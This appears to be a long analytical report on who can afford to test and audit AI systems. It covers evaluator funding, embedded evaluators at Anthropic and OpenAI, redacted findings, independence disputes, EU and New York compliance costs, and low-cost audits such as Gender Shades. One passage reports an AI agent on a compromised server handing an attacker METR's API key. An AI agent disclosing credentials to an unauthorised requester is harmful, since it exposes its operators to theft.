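Limited access to AI systems, like high costs, could leave testing to a few organisations. Researchers can help separate the two causes by comparing tests that differ in price with tests that differ in whether the developer has to agree.

| | Anyone can run the test | The developer has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly cheap | Bias and harmful-content tests: many outsiders | Reading a closed model's hidden layers: very few outsiders |
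| Expensive | Large agent benchmarks: a few funded groups | Investigations inside a developer: METR, AISI and a few others |

Cost and access both seem to limit who tests AI systems. Fewer testers run large agent benchmarks than bias tests, although neither needs permission, which suggests that cost matters. Fewer outsiders examine hidden layers than test for bias, although both are cheap, which suggests that access matters. These comparisons are rough because the tests also require different skills.

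Models with public weights help separate the causes. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they are much cheaper to run than closed models, and that nobody controls access to them. But measuring their hacking ability on a simulated network still requires a range, and AISI describes its own as "expert-built". Open access to the model therefore doesn't remove the fixed cost or the shortage of experts.

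That shortage is partly a matter of money. Governments struggle to match private salaries, and about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. But a larger budget can't quickly produce experienced auditors. If nearly all of them already have jobs, a new grant may at first just move them from one evaluator to another at higher pay.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to the company's people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Few challengers could assemble such a team, and those with the money to do so still might not get access to the company's people.

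In the challenger's calculation, the developer's refusal brings *p* close to zero for any claim that depends on inside information, so the test isn't worth running at any price. Even the $168 run on Zero Energy depended on permission, because AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that was not yet public, with its cyber safeguards switched off. A challenger with a copy of the range and the same $168 would have had to wait for the release and test the model with its safeguards on.

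## Who pays for independent evaluation today

AISI could spend five months building Zero Energy because British taxpayers fund the institute. Private organisations that test frontier models rely on a mix of donations, free use of developers' models, fees and investors' money. METR's finances are the easiest to follow because it names its donors and says whose money it refuses.

### Donations

METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The project raised roughly $38 million for AI evaluation, including about $17 million for METR. Other donors METR lists include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. AISI has also given money, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the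 European AI Office.

The $17 million Audacious grant would cover METR's three main lines of work for less than 14 months, given that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each in 2026. One of the three, risk assessment, is meant to recur, with METR examining each company as a whole and then combining the results into a public picture of the industry, so it would need continued funding.

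METR also doesn't accept gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since people who worry about AI and got rich working on it would be likely donors.

### Free credits

METR pays its staff from donations, but AI developers supply much of its computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

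The theft of METR's key for public models showed how much this help is worth. In March 2026, an attacker found an AI-written app that a METR researcher had put on a server. A flaw in the app had silently switched off its login check, and the attacker asked an AI agent there for the key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (2026) reports that, over three weeks, the attacker used up $600,000 of credits that a developer had donated.

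METR didn't notice at the time. It was used to going through a lot of tokens, and because it wasn't paying for them, it had no bill to check. It also couldn't set a spending limit on its keys.

At retail prices, $600,000 would have paid for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard 15 times. It would also buy 4,000 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, or about two years of one person working full-time. If METR's ordinary use were half the thief's $200,000 a week, its credits would be worth $5.2 million a year, as much as it wanted for an entire line of work. The true figure could be quite different, but METR would struggle to replace the credits with donations.

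METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it does not count free tokens as funding. The distinction is partly reasonable, because staff cannot keep tokens as income, and an evaluator that bought its own would be giving donors' money to the companies it tests. But a developer can withdraw free tokens as easily as it can cancel a contract, and losing either would similarly disrupt an evaluator that had planned its work around it.

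### Fees and investors

Other evaluators, including specialists and large contractors, sell their services. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Developers rarely publish what they pay, so it is hard to say how much of the field depends on fees.

Commercial testing grew partly out of developers' demand for benchmark scores to advertise new models. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations still measure only performance, not how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary. Booz Allen presumably has a commercial interest in selling those tests, but his complaint fits the pattern in which buyers pay for results that help sell a product.

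Investors have put large sums into some testing firms. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Goodfire, which develops methods for reading models' internals, announced $50 million that April, and Anthropic was among the investors. Investors expect a firm to grow, and with so few frontier developers, growth depends on keeping those developers as customers.

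For-profit evaluators can also have political conflicts of interest. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety leader who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

### Evaluators inside the developers

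On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic is embedding outsiders because it can't publish everything that bears on safety, but it can show evaluators the evidence and let them report their conclusions.

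Six METR researchers have laptops from Anthropic, space in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to a report in Ukrainian, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Sizov, 2026). It can remove only material in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged advice and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

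Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. METR is in the tier with the most access, while evaluators in the other two see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

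OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay in publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
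| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors, for METR's part |
| What they examine | Models, safety practices and risk management | An agreed scope for each |
| What the company can remove | Material in narrow, fixed categories | Confidential information |
| Who decides on publication | METR | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for delays |

"Confidential information" could cover much more than Anthropic's fixed categories, depending on how OpenAI uses the right. OpenAI also chose Goodfire, so a firm with money from Anthropic now examines Anthropic's main rival. Such an investment could make people doubt a harsh finding about OpenAI as well as a favorable one about Anthropic.

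If the six METR researchers work at Anthropic full time, their labour is worth about $1.8 million a year at $150 an hour. Anthropic could easily afford this, but METR has a rule against taking company money, so philanthropists pay to inspect a very large business. The rule protects METR from financial pressure by the company it inspects, but it also limits how many such teams can exist, because each new team needs new donors.

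### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

When Anthropic announced the October terms, METR had already spent two months inside the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. This matters because a company that uses its models to help build their successors could improve them faster than outsiders can track.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included about fifteen interviews. At $150 an hour, that is about $165,000 of labour. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

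Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, showing it benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on how the company divided its computing power, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

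Much less of this reached the public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

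*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers can see that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but they can't check its reasons.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, the rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. A sceptic who thinks progress has barely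 sped up could therefore accept all the public data and still disagree with METR, and METR can't publish the evidence that might settle the argument. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be very useful to a rival. But Anthropic itself decided how much to remove. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer removals but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and wants the US Congress to ask for the full version.

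Companies haven't always removed so much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

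The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a better description.

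A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This correction depended on reading the private report, so black-box testing could not have produced it.

### The dispute over independence

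By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that has grown from eight founding members to twelve, published an open letter on September 18 that set out what it would take to make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, which in outline are:

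1. Evaluators are independent. Frontier companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to remove material, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
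4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

The conditions leave companies a lot of discretion. The first bans payments that depend on the findings but allows an ordinary fee. The third would let Anthropic defend many of its November removals as protection of intellectual property. The fourth calls for funding that continues after a harsh report but doesn't specify who should provide it. The letter's request that companies pick independent evaluators also leaves the choice to them.

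Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about AI, thinks the letter's signatories have a deeper problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections between AI firms, the Forum's members and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how giving can do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

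The circle of people and organizations involved is quite small. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR lists Longview's fund among its donors.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the companies' environmental inspectors. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman doesn't try to show that any connection changed a finding. The argument is about whether the public has good reason to trust these organisations, and shared funders can weaken that trust even if everyone is honest. METR's rule on donations doesn't fully address this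 concern, because it excludes employees of AI companies but not people who have invested in them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who can't examine people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and, above all, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

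The objection about authority seems to me the hardest to answer, because the comparison with bank examiners fails there. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its examiners to leave.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Leicht had warned that opponents would point to such connections between evaluators, their funders and the policy groups that want to make evaluation compulsory.

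Some of the people most worried about AI also criticise evaluators. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators aren't independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. Critics with very different politics therefore agree that evaluators are too close to the industry, but they want opposite things. The White House favours letting the industry police itself, which wouldn't make evaluators more independent of it.

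METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to test its models. They have a point, since the field has only a few hundred specialists and a rule as strict as the one for accountants could exclude many of them.

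METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its assurances are. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk and found that the case didn't adequately support that conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Including the November disagreement about the early-warning threshold, METR has published two findings against a company it depends on for access, which an evaluator captured by Anthropic would be very unlikely to do.

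These findings don't rebut critics' suspicion that evaluators exaggerate the danger, since a donor who fears AI might welcome both. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up research substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR had been looking for an alarming answer, it would probably have expected one.

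Leicht would have for-profit companies carry out evaluations, and government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry commission them. This would break the link between evaluators and campaigners, but the companies would depend on their customers, who would gain the influence that donors have now.

### What companies did with the findings

An evaluator can be well funded and independent and still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies act on what outside evaluators find. The team collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the reports' findings in stages.

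| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company | 25 |

A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. The team also checked whether the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy and found documented influence for 40, but only one case involved binding action.

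The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a company that quietly fixes a problem counts as not responding. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, because announcing a fix means admitting a fault and may help attackers find similar ones. Developers may also fix some problems before the evaluator's report comes out. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted. Casper also signed the Forum's letter and has long argued for deeper outside access, but the counting rules are explicit enough that someone who disagrees with them can apply different ones.

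There were about seven significant findings for each documented response. If each finding costs a donor $55,000, the price of the 30,000-run test for leaked card numbers, then a documented response costs nearly $400,000. Some findings are still worth funding because they warn buyers or inform voters even if the developer does nothing.

The study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. The Forum's letter sets weaker conditions. A company could meet all five, and give evaluators everything they asked for, without fixing any of the problems they found.

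## The cost of proving reliability for smaller developers and buyers

Donors pay METR to inspect Anthropic, but a twelve-person company that sells software for sorting job applications usually has to pay for its own proof that the software works. The company may have to satisfy a regulator, a customer or both. Organisations that use the software can have duties too, even though they didn't build it and often can't examine how it works.

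### What a company has to produce

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest set of duties, with extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

The provider of such a system (the company that puts it on the market) has to write technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system meets the rules. It has to use training and test data of adequate quality, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a plan for monitoring the system after the sale, and a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. The system has to go through a conformity assessment before it is sold, which is a formal check that all these requirements are met.

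Most providers of hiring, credit and education software can do that check themselves. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through whatever assessment the law for that product requires.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The standards explaining how to comply and the national authorities were both late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

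The rules also favour companies that are already selling. A provider that puts a system on the market before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A competitor that enters the market after that date has to meet all of them. This advantage may not last long, because AI companies update their products often.

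New York City's Local Law 144 demands much less than the AI Act, but it already applies. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a certification body checks whether the organisation complies. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, so it doesn't establish that any particular product is accurate.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Local Law 144 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
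|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Mainly the provider | The employer | Any organisation that wants the certificate |
| What they produce | Documentation, tests, a quality system, a monitoring plan | A yearly bias audit, a public summary, notices to applicants | Procedures for managing AI |
| Who checks | Often the provider itself | An independent auditor | A certification body |
| Position in December 2026 | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In force since July 2023 | Voluntary |

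### What the cost estimates assume

Many cost estimates for the AI Act trace back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. Its best-known figure is that compliance costs 17% of total investment in AI, which DataGuidance reported under the headline *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. At that rate, a company that invests €1 million in AI would spend €170,000 on compliance.

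The cost depends heavily on whether a company already has a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros, and Ben Mueller included that expense in a rival cost study for the Center for Data Innovation. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and said that counting it would be "misleading".

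Both sides could be right about different companies. A maker of medical devices has probably had a quality system for years, but a new software company probably hasn't. If a quality system costs €200,000 and the company invests €1 million in AI, the Commission left out a cost larger than all those it counted. A study for the UK government makes a related criticism of Renda and colleagues, who added up the cost for the whole EU and so could not show whether small companies suffer disproportionately.

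The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimates the cost at €229,444 for a small or medium-sized company that gets help from EU innovation hubs and testing facilities. The estimate is higher without that help. Intellera (2022), which built on the 2021 study to estimate costs for such companies, supports regulation but warns that high compliance costs can easily cripple them.

The July amendments give smaller companies some relief. These companies can fill in a simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept, and scale their quality system to their size. The relief now covers "small mid-caps", which Steptoe, a law firm, describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small and medium-sized companies can also simplify parts of the quality system, but only if they have no partner or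 linked companies.

When the Commission proposed the changes, eeNews Europe reported that simpler documentation would save €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". Simpler documentation does little to reduce the cost of testing, because the amended law still requires the same rigour from small providers.

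Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has no standard price, but preparation could cost far more than the audit. Suppose a company needs 800 hours to write and introduce its procedures, and the certifier needs ten days to audit them. At $150 an hour, the preparation would cost $120,000 and the audit $12,000. A company with good records might need far fewer hours. The certifier also returns for yearly checks, which add to the cost.

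American estimates for audits vary just as widely. In NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre puts the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while the Certification Working Group calls the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. NTIA thought the costs could be managed, for example if auditors shared the work of developing standards and built on companies' internal checks. But "audit" can mean anything from a page of statistics to a long inspection of a company, so an average price would be of little use.

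### A cheap audit that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers who let software decide, or heavily influence, whom they hire or promote. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

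A New York City bias audit can be very cheap. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) lists a price of $1,950, or $3,950 for two or three tools, and estimates that complex audits by large firms cost in the low-to-mid five figures. Langley sells these audits and few competitors publish their prices, so the low figure may not be typical.

The law has no exemption for small employers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But several employers can use the same audit if it includes data from all of them, and Bloomberg Government reports that some software vendors arrange one for their customers.

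Small employers may have more trouble with data than with the fee. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told CFO that smaller companies should push the job onto the vendor because they "won't have enough data to do a real audit". Suppose 10 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women advance. The ratio of women's to men's rates is again 0.8, but its 95% confidence range runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the software could be badly biased against women or against men. With 2,000 applicants of each sex advancing at the same rates, the range would be about 0.75 to 0.86. An employer that hires five people a year can't get that many applicants by spending more on the audit.

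Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have put the audit where nobody could find it. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its software because a recruiter has the final say. Two companies could use the same product and reach opposite conclusions, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge either. An outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

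Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Price probably explains little of why they found so few, since every Fortune 500 company could afford $1,950. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

The incentives are a more likely explanation. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, about 280 times Langley's price, but an employer that expects no inspection can ignore it. Publishing a bad ratio could also help an applicant sue for discrimination, which might cost far more than the fine.

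Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, whose staff found at least 17 problems in 32 published audits where the city had found one. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

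The audits that employers did publish often left out people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 40 applicants don't state their sex, and 8 of them advance. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data like this could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8.

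They also spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. At $150 an hour, even 200 hours would cost $30,000, about 15 times Langley's price for producing an audit. The law therefore made it much more expensive for challengers to check compliance than for employers to comply.

### Whether thresholds protect small companies

Much of the cost of compliance, like the cost of building a private test, stays the same however much a company sells. A $200,000 bill is 20% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.002% for one that earns $10 billion. This is the main reason to fear that assurance duties protect large incumbents. The Commission notes that most companies already have a quality system, which adds to the concern because the companies without one are probably the newest.

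The usual response is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that revenue threshold, $200,000 is about 0.04% of annual revenue. The twelve-person hiring company is far below both thresholds.

SB 53 has a revenue threshold, but it covers the most capable models, which few small companies could afford to train anyway. Such a threshold is harder to justify for hiring or medical software, because a small vendor's faulty product can harm as many people as a large vendor's. The EU has therefore mostly simplified small companies' duties instead of removing them.

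Thresholds can also discourage growth. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, argues that a sudden change to full duties can keep companies from expanding in the EU. ACT has an interest in lighter rules, but there is evidence of this effect in US financial regulation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls and requires larger ones to have an auditor confirm the result. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million got extra time to comply, and Congress later permanently exempted them from the auditor's confirmation. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies below the threshold had tried to stay there, for example by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders.

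In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the same cutoff. The rules made companies report earnings more cautiously but imposed real costs, and on balance they reduced the market value of small companies.

These studies are evidence that fixed duties hurt small companies and that thresholds change behaviour, but they don't show how large the effects will be in AI. Financial auditors had a licensed profession and long-established accounting rules, while AI assessors don't yet have standards. Many AI providers will also assess themselves, which should cost less than hiring an auditor. A publicly traded company can't easily claim that the accounting rules don't apply to it, whereas an employer in New York can easily claim that the rules on hiring software don't apply to the software it uses.

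The EU extended relief to companies with up to 749 staff, but a company that keeps growing will still reach the point where full duties begin. The relief also binds only regulators, so a large customer can still insist on a full quality system or an ISO certificate, and a small vendor that wants the contract will have to pay for it.

### Buyers who can't check the claim

A hospital or city council has to answer for what its software does but depends on the vendor for evidence. *Null Compliance* describes the same problem in hiring, where most employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to its workings or training data.

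Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its software flags 90% of patients whose condition is about to worsen. The hospital could run the software on the records of 100 past patients whose condition did worsen. If clinicians need half an hour to review each record, the review takes 50 hours and costs $7,500 at $150 an hour. Software that catches only 75% would miss about 25 patients instead of 10, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

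A hospital can afford this test, but only if the vendor lets it try the software before signing a contract. The hospital also has to count false alarms among the many patients who were fine, and it needs someone who can set up the test. If 100 hospitals each did this, they would spend $750,000 in total to answer much the same question. They couldn't just rely on one hospital's result, because the software might work less well on another hospital's patients.

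Some public bodies have not yet begun testing the AI they use. Government Technology reports that New York State agencies use AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, catch fraudulent applications for driving licences and assist older adults. The state comptroller found that the agencies had too little central guidance and oversight. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

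The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. The July amendments require the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for this, which should save time. But a council still needs the vendor's help to answer questions about how the system works.

Small developers are often buyers too, because they build on other companies' models. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. But if a company has clearly ruled out turning its AI system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to hand over documentation to a developer who makes that change anyway. The small developer then has to produce the missing evidence itself or choose another supplier.

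Buyers have some power because they can refuse to buy. One company told NTIA that developers have little reason to pay for outside audits unless the law or their customers demand them. A council that demands an ISO certificate moves the cost to the vendor, but gets evidence about the vendor's procedures and may lose bids from small companies. The council could instead ask for a trial on its own past cases before it pays. This would probably cost a small vendor less than a certificate, and the council would learn more about the product.

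## Contesting a system with little money

A council can ask a vendor for a trial because the vendor wants its business. Outsiders with no contract to offer have to test what a company already sells, and some have changed what large companies do while spending very little. Their successes are the best evidence that high prices don't determine who can challenge AI.

### Gender Shades

The best-known cheap audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies people in photographs as men or women. It used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, whose parliaments had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. The photographs were on government websites under permissive licences. Three people labelled them, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin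 type.

One product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The researchers published no budget, but the test needed only 3,810 queries. If three people spent a minute each on every photograph, the labelling would have taken 64 hours and cost about $9,500 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Such a small test was enough because the difference was so large. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence range for their 34.7% error rate is roughly 29% to 40%.

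In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the photographs through the new versions of the three companies' products. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days until the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |

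The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, far more than the new versions of Microsoft's and Face++'s products. This suggests that the audit caused the improvements, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The companies that improved probably hadn't just trained their products on the test photographs, because the researchers had kept those private.

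The improvements may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing sex, the task that public audits had tested. Companies may therefore fix only what an audit measures, and a challenger who wants another task fixed may have to pay for another audit.

### Two tests from 2025

In 2022, Instacart, a large American grocery delivery company, bought Eversight, a firm with AI software for experimenting with prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how the group worked with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organisation More Perfect Union to find out what prices customers were shown. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices without having to buy anything. The researchers received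 prices from 437 people for five shops, and 193 of the submissions were complete enough to use.

About three quarters of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and basket totals varied by about 7%. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart was ending all its price tests.

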